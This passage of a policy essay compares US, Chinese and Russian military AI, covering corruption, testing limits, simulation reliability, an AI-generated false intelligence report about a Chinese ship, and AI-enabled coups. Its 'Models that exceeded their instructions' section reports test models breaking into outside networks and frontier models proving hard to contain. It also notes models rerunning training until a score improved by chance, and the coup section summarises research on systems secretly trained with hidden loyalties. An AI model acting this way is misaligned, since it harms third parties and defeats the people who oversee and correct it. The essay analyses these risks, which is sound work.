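Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University expects the disruption to pass. In the CSIS collection, he predicts that the new commanders will be better educated and more technically literate, and notes that they will inherit large stocks of drones and precise missiles. China has also protected an important weapons project from political turmoil before. It tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, during the second year of the Cultural Revolution and 32 months after its first atomic bomb test.

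### Corruption and weak testing

The purges have hit the Rocket Force hardest. All four of its past commanders have been purged, and the investigation into its purchasing covers the years since its creation in 2015. Lin and colleagues also describe corruption in the navy's purchasing. They cite the first Zhou-class nuclear submarine, which sank at a Wuhan shipyard in mid-2024 while being prepared for sea trials, but they do not show that corruption caused the accident.

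Official accusations are weak evidence of how much damage corruption has done. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a red herring, because bribery has long been normal throughout the PLA. *When Loyalty Becomes Liability*, from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, points out that editorials accused Zhang and Liu of harming "combat effectiveness construction", a charge missing from earlier cases. The new charge may mean that Xi blames them for slow modernisation, but the party also needed to explain why it was removing two respected commanders.

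Corruption could be especially harmful to an AI project, because a buyer cannot judge a model by looking at it. A dishonest supplier could tune its product to pass a known test, and a bribed official could choose an easy one. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's CSET, examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that Chinese specialists worried about inadequate military standards and testing, as well as poor sensors and insecure networks.

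### What Chinese officers worry about

More recent Chinese writing raises similar problems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) finds that many PLA decision-makers have begun to recognise how hard it will be to integrate AI into their forces. The RAND study draws on more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals linked to the PLA.

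Realistic training data is scarce, particularly for underwater operations and complex air combat. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little modern combat experience. PLA researchers propose more data collection, common measurement standards and simulated data. Simulated data is cheap to produce, but a model trained on it will learn any mistaken assumptions the programmers built into the simulation.

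The PLA also worries about its commanders. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or deal with surprises. Such officers would probably find it hard to reject a bad recommendation from a machine. Chinese writers suggest standard courses in AI, and one group proposes temporarily sending personnel to large civilian construction projects that use it.

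Some PLA authors fear that AI will make commanders overlook information that does not fit the patterns it has found. Others worry about hidden backdoors, fake signals meant to mislead the AI, and attacks on computing centres and power plants. Wang and colleagues caution that academic articles may not reflect what military units do. The American armed forces have some of the same problems, including data they have been trying to organise since 2021.

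### Companies, chips and the army

A Chinese company could hardly refuse military work as openly as Anthropic did. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The PLA may not need a company's help, because it can download the weights of models such as DeepSeek's. In August 2025 one PLA unit asked suppliers for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

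Turning a public model into a reliable military system is harder. Engineers need secret data to adapt it, and the people who understand the model best usually work for the company. Companies that want American chips or foreign customers also have a commercial reason to avoid military work, or at least to hide their involvement. In January 2025, for example, the United States restricted exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the grounds that its research helped to modernise China's armed forces.

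*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studies how the PLA draws on civilian AI to modernise. Outsiders know much less about how well the resulting systems work. Stokes (2024) warned a US congressional commission that China's military uses of AI are "still shrouded in secrecy".

The shortage of advanced chips limits some of the PLA's uses of AI more than others. A drone that recognises tanks needs only a small processor, and a headquarters can run a translation system on a few servers. Training a leading model, or running thousands of AI agents on weapons research, takes far more hardware, and the PLA would have to compete with Chinese companies for it. The Emerging Technology Observatory uses the PLA's purchasing documents to argue for tighter American limits on chips. The documents show that military units want more computing power,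 but not how much a lack of it has delayed any weapon.

### A party that wants control

The PLA serves the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. Political officers work alongside its commanders to ensure their loyalty. John Culver of the Brookings Institution traces Xi's concern with obedience partly to 1989, when senior commanders at first opposed using the army against protesters in Beijing. The PLA's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority over the armed forces.

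Officers who have watched this happen may be reluctant to act without permission, which would waste much of the speed that AI offers. Xi could instead use AI to direct more of the fighting from Beijing. That would suit the party, but local commanders would be badly placed if an enemy cut their communications, a risk that already worries Chinese specialists.

The party is also cautious about what AI systems generate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* lists party rules first among the obstacles to military use of generative AI. But Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles about making military AI "politically reliable", perhaps because PLA writers assume it will be. Xi agreed with Trump in November that humans should take part in military decisions. This fits the party's existing preferences, and he probably gave up little by agreeing.

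Christensen also warns that if Xi removed generals for telling him that the PLA would not be ready in time, their successors have a strong incentive to send him only good news. Xi might then hear that an AI weapon worked when it did not, and overestimate China's strength in a crisis.

### Signs of speed

The PLA is nevertheless trying to use AI almost everywhere. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) examines thousands of its requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI for many uses, including improving sensors, combining data and helping commanders make decisions. These requests are only evidence of what units want, but their number suggests that demand extends well beyond a few research institutes.

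China can also reorganise its forces quickly when Xi orders it. In April 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force and set up the Information Support Force, which had its own university 14 months later. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to borrow from civilian industry, including China's automated factories, self-driving vehicles and commercial drones, to move supplies faster with fewer people.

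*Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (Defense News, April 2026) described the PLA as behind the United States overall. It quoted one Taiwan-based analyst who thought China might already be ahead in AI for drone swarms, though both countries keep that technology secret.

In December, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, gave a stronger warning. He said that China had created its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American system that links sensors to weapons across the armed forces. In the past year, he said, China had integrated AI and quantum computing into it much faster than "we could have imagined". *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that such a network could help China find and hit moving targets, such as American aircraft carriers,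 at very long range.

Rounds may have seen classified evidence, but his quoted remarks contain no figures or examples, and he was speaking at a defence conference where many people want higher military spending. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, also expressed surprise on the same panel, but at China's test of an anti-missile weapon in space. The head of Booz Allen, a contractor that sells AI services to the government, said that Nvidia's Blackwell and H200 chips were the kind an army would use in a targeting network. These statements are good evidence that Washington is worried, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese network can do.

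### Russia

Russia now depends on other countries for both chips and models, although Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. There is less public evidence on Russia's military AI than on China's. Much of the evidence on Russia comes from Russian and Ukrainian officials, whose countries are at war and who have reasons to exaggerate.

Russia's most obvious weakness is its lack of computing power. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, built Russia's top-ranked supercomputer in 2021 with 1,592 Nvidia processors. In 2024 the American company xAI opened a data centre with about 100,000 newer ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, and TSMC stopped making processors that Russian companies had designed. Smugglers still bring in chips, but smuggling enough for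 a large data centre is much harder than smuggling enough for drones.

Many specialists left Russia after the invasion. Maksut Shadaev, Russia's digital development minister, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year. He added that four-fifths of them still worked for Russian companies, though he had reason to play down the loss. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business. The parent company kept a group of engineers abroad, renamed itself Nebius and now builds AI data centres for Western customers.

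Russian companies reduce the gap by building on foreign models. Yandex began training one of its main 2025 models from the published weights of Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. But Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models at any time.

The Kremlin, like Xi, has reasons to distrust its own commanders. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, sent his men towards Moscow in a short-lived mutiny. Corruption is also a problem. In 2025 a Russian court sentenced Timur Ivanov, a former deputy defence minister, to 13 years in prison.

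Yet Russian forces have adapted quickly in Ukraine. In 2024 they began using large numbers of drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which Ukraine could not jam. That year the defence ministry set up Rubikon, a centre that develops drone tactics and trains crews. Moscow announced plans for a separate drone branch in December 2024 and had set it up by November 2025. Ukraine's air force counted about 800 Russian attack drones and decoys in a single night in September 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence says it has found small Nvidia computers in some Russian drones. If so, sanctions have not kept out the hardware for simple AI.

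Russia's success with drones does not show that it could organise a large AI project. Drones are cheap, and crews find out within days whether a change works. A leading model, by contrast, requires a huge investment in computing power, and nobody can practise a disarming strike. Russia is therefore more likely to copy other countries' military AI than to lead, but it could copy some of it very quickly, and its nuclear weapons would still protect it from a state with better AI.

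### How the three countries compare

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The best public models, but the Pentagon has excluded the top-ranked company | Roughly three to eight months behind, with published weights that the PLA can use freely | No comparable models; builds on Chinese ones |
| Chips | About 75% of the world's AI computing power | About 15% | Very little; relies on imports and smuggling |
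| Organisational change | Slow purchasing and rival services | Fast when Xi gives an order, but many senior officers are new or acting | Fast with cheap drones in wartime, unproven elsewhere |
| Political control | Congress, courts, companies and employees can all cause delays | Xi can overrule almost anyone, but may not hear bad news | Putin has similar power and similar problems |

The United States is clearly ahead in models and chips, and Russia is clearly last. Of the three, only the United States looks able to gain a large lead in models soon. China's best chance of a military advantage is to field its forces faster, but it is uncertain whether it could. Its commercial drones, factories and central authority should help, while the purges probably hurt most in the large joint operations China would need against the United States.

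The evidence for comparing these organisations is uneven. American auditors publish detailed reports on the Pentagon's delays, and Hicks and Sherman described Replicator's problems as insiders. China and Russia publish nothing similar about their weapons, so American forces may seem slower relative to theirs than they really are.

Xi or Putin could probably start a military AI project sooner than an American president could, and could take the chips and engineers it needed. But Congress, journalists and dissatisfied employees slow American projects down and also expose the ones that are failing. Chinese or Russian officials who knew a project was failing would have more reason to keep quiet.

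## Whether a government could trust and command the system it built

A government that got past these delays would still have to decide whether to rely on its new system in a war against a nuclear power. It would need good evidence that the system's plans would work, and it would have to keep control of both the AI and the people in charge of it. Washington, Beijing and Moscow would all face these problems, and none could solve them just by spending more.

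### Why nobody can rehearse the war

In the earlier example, the leader needed a better than 95.2 per cent chance of success before a disarming strike made sense. Showing by trial that a plan was that reliable would take 62 successes in a row, but a disarming strike can be tried only once. The figure is 62 because a plan just short of the threshold would still succeed that many times in a row about one time in 20, a risk of error that statisticians commonly accept.

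A state can test some parts of the system, for example by having its navy practise tracking its own submarines or its hackers attack a copy of an enemy network. But a campaign depends on thousands of machines and people working together, as Fearon stresses, and even familiar equipment can fail in combat. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that people aboard the cruiser mistook the jet for an incoming Houthi missile, and that navy investigators found a series of problems behind the mistake. This happened even though the navy had operated cruisers of this class since 1983 and was fighting an enemy far weaker than China or Russia.

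An AI could fight the war millions of times in simulation, but the simulation would lack some of the information that mattered most. Simulation works well for Go because a simulated board follows exactly the same rules as a real one. A simulated China would rest on guesses about how well Chinese equipment works and what Chinese officers would do. Armed forces also keep some radar and radio settings unused in peacetime so that enemies cannot record them.

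Suppose a plan succeeds in 99 per cent of simulated wars. If the simulation describes the enemy correctly, the plan really does have a 99 per cent chance. If the simulation is wrong in some important way, the chance is only 50 per cent. With v as the probability that the simulation is right,

chance of success = 0.99 × v + 0.50 × (1 − v)

| Confidence in the simulation (v) | Real chance of success |
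|---|---|
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 96.6% |

To reach 95.2 per cent, the leader would have to be more than 92 per cent sure that the simulation was right. Running it a million times instead of a thousand would measure the 99 per cent more precisely but would not raise v.

A more capable planner could make the problem worse by comparing more plans. Suppose every plan has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the simulation's estimates are typically off by eight percentage points in either direction. The best-looking of 1,000 plans would score about 86 per cent, and the best of a million about 99 per cent. The AI would have picked the plan whose chances the simulation overestimated most. The models in Epoch AI's research test did something similar when they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance.

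A government could check its simulation against events it can observe, such as how a rival's fleet responds to an exercise. That would raise v somewhat, but peacetime behaviour is an imperfect guide to war, and a rival that knows it is being watched can behave deceptively.

Experience in a smaller war is probably the best substitute. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the investigation of a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February, which killed an estimated 120 children. American forces were using AI to select targets on a large scale, reportedly for the first time. According to the Los Angeles Times, investigators blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. These were failures in the organisation using the AI, and a more intelligent model could not have used a note it never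 received. Even a flawless campaign against Iran would have been weak evidence of how the same system would perform against China.

### Models that exceeded their instructions

A plan can also fail because the AI does something nobody ordered. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during tests. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares these incidents to a test missile that veers off course after launch, and is sceptical of people who see them as evidence of bad intentions.

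Anthropic published its own assessment in September. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined.

This kind of mistake would be especially dangerous in a military system, because its developers would have to train it on simulated wars. A model practising on a copy of the Russian electricity grid might attack the real one. In a crisis, Moscow could take the attack for the start of a war, and Washington would have to explain that it had not ordered it.

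The most powerful models may be the hardest to control. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees' opinions are weaker evidence than published test results, but these employees know the models well. A government seeking the largest possible lead would want the models they are worried about.

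A cautious government would test such a model before using it and then restrict what it could do, and both steps would reduce the advantage. A hacking system cannot attack anything if its operators never connect it to an outside network. If a system proposes 1,000 actions an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each one, the headquarters needs 34 officers checking without a break. Doubts about control would delay some uses less than others, because the government could still use the model for work that people can check without time pressure, such as finding flaws in its own software.

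If both sides spend an extra six months on testing, the leader's edge in fielded systems lasts just as long but begins later. If only the leader does, a six-month edge disappears. The leader would give up little by agreeing to a common testing period, provided it could verify the rival's compliance.

### The pressure to go ahead anyway

Fear of losing the lead works against this caution. By August 2026, more than 1,300 AI workers had called for slower development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Opponents, including some in the Trump administration, asked "What about China?" because they feared losing an American lead they put at roughly six months.

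If a government thinks its rival is equally likely to catch up at any time in the next six months, another month of testing carries about a one-in-six chance of losing the lead. If that month would cut the risk of losing control of the system from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, it is worthwhile only if losing control would be at least 5.6 times as bad as losing the lead (1/6 ÷ 0.03). That threshold falls to 1.4 times if the rival might take up to two years, and rises to 11 times if the rival will catch up within three months. A government therefore has the strongest reason to skip testing when its lead is shortest, even though it would then have the least time to benefit from the system.

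The Pentagon has chosen to adopt AI quickly. In January Hegseth announced a strategy to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials argue that the country cannot risk facing China with inferior AI. But different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that they have no single standard for verifying AI output.

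### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

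The mistake began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, who gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI rewrite this conclusion as a standard official report, then sent it out.

Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not examine the intelligence more closely until shortly before the operation, when they discovered the error and called off the boarding.

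The account relies on anonymous sources and has gaps. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

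One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war." That is possible, but the United States and China have had more serious incidents without fighting. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, killing three Chinese citizens, and a Chinese pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane in 2001. The Belgrade bombing also shows that intelligence staff could misidentify a Chinese target before they had chatbots.

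AI seems to have made this error harder to notice. An analyst who is unsure may write hesitantly or leave gaps, so the reader knows to check. A chatbot can present a bad guess as confidently as a well-supported finding, and in the same format. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Commanders preparing to stop a moving ship also had a reason to hurry.

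A rule that people must make the final decision would not have prevented the mistake. People asked the question, circulated the answer and prepared the raid, and Biddle stresses that the chatbot was under direct human supervision throughout. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could also give leaders false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. It calls for governments to examine conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems as well as the nuclear command network. The report about the ship came from outside that network, yet it could have contributed to a crisis between two nuclear powers.

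Wider use would make such errors more frequent even if each report were fairly reliable. If 1 per cent of the Pentagon's three million staff each wrote one AI-assisted report a week, they would produce 30,000 a week. Suppose one in 1,000 contained a dangerous error and reviewers caught 99 per cent of those. About 16 would still get through every year. Most would probably do no harm. But the officials who stopped the boarding had time to take a second look, and leaders who received a false report about Chinese missiles during a crisis might have only minutes to check it.

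### Who would control the system at home

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that an AI that could help a commander defeat a foreign army could also help that commander seize power at home. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse. In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

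Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly order that military AI obey him personally. A developer or official could secretly train a system to serve one person while it appeared to serve the state, and that system might pass its hidden loyalty on to the successors it helped build. A small group might have sole access to an AI that was exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units stayed out of it.

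Turchin had a related worry about his proposed worldwide surveillance system. He feared that officials might use a government's AI for private ends, and that corrupt leaders would care more about staying in power and making money than about good strategy. The agency running the surveillance would also be very hard to oversee.

Leaders who foresee these dangers have reason to divide control of the system, but history suggests that this can weaken an army. Saddam Hussein feared a coup, so in the early years of Iraq's war with Iran he restricted his officers' training and made them refer many decisions to Baghdad, and his army fought badly. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave his commanders more freedom, and they did much better. The Chinese Communist Party's insistence on political control could weaken China's military in a similar way.

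Nuclear weapons raise the same conflict between control and speed. In 1962 the United States began fitting some of its weapons with locks that required a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the air force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The air force denies this.

Sharing authority need not cause much delay if a government designs the arrangement well. Suppose each of five officials has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in a crisis, and that all these chances are independent.

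| Who must approve | Chance that plotters can use the system | Chance that enough officials are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 10% | 90% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring approval from any three of five officials is safer than trusting one person and makes the system more likely to be available. But if a president appoints all five for their loyalty, their decisions are not independent and the rule protects much less. Officials from rival institutions would be a better check, but would probably take longer to agree.

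Restricting the strongest model to a few dozen users makes it more likely that its faults will go unnoticed until a war. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want auditors to check models for secret loyalties, several institutions to share access to the most dangerous capabilities, and developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. Each measure would take time and bring more people into a secret project. A general might also object to a weapon that can refuse orders, since it might refuse a lawful one by mistake.

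Such limits already cause disputes. Hegseth excluded Anthropic partly because it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A private company is an odd protector of civil liberties, but a government that can exclude every supplier that sets conditions faces one less check on its power.

The danger of a coup would not slow every government down. A leader who wanted more power at home would have an extra reason to hurry, and could use the race with a foreign rival to justify secrecy and personal control. That leader would also face the worst version of the control problem, because once the AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused orders, few people would be left who could stop it if it disobeyed.
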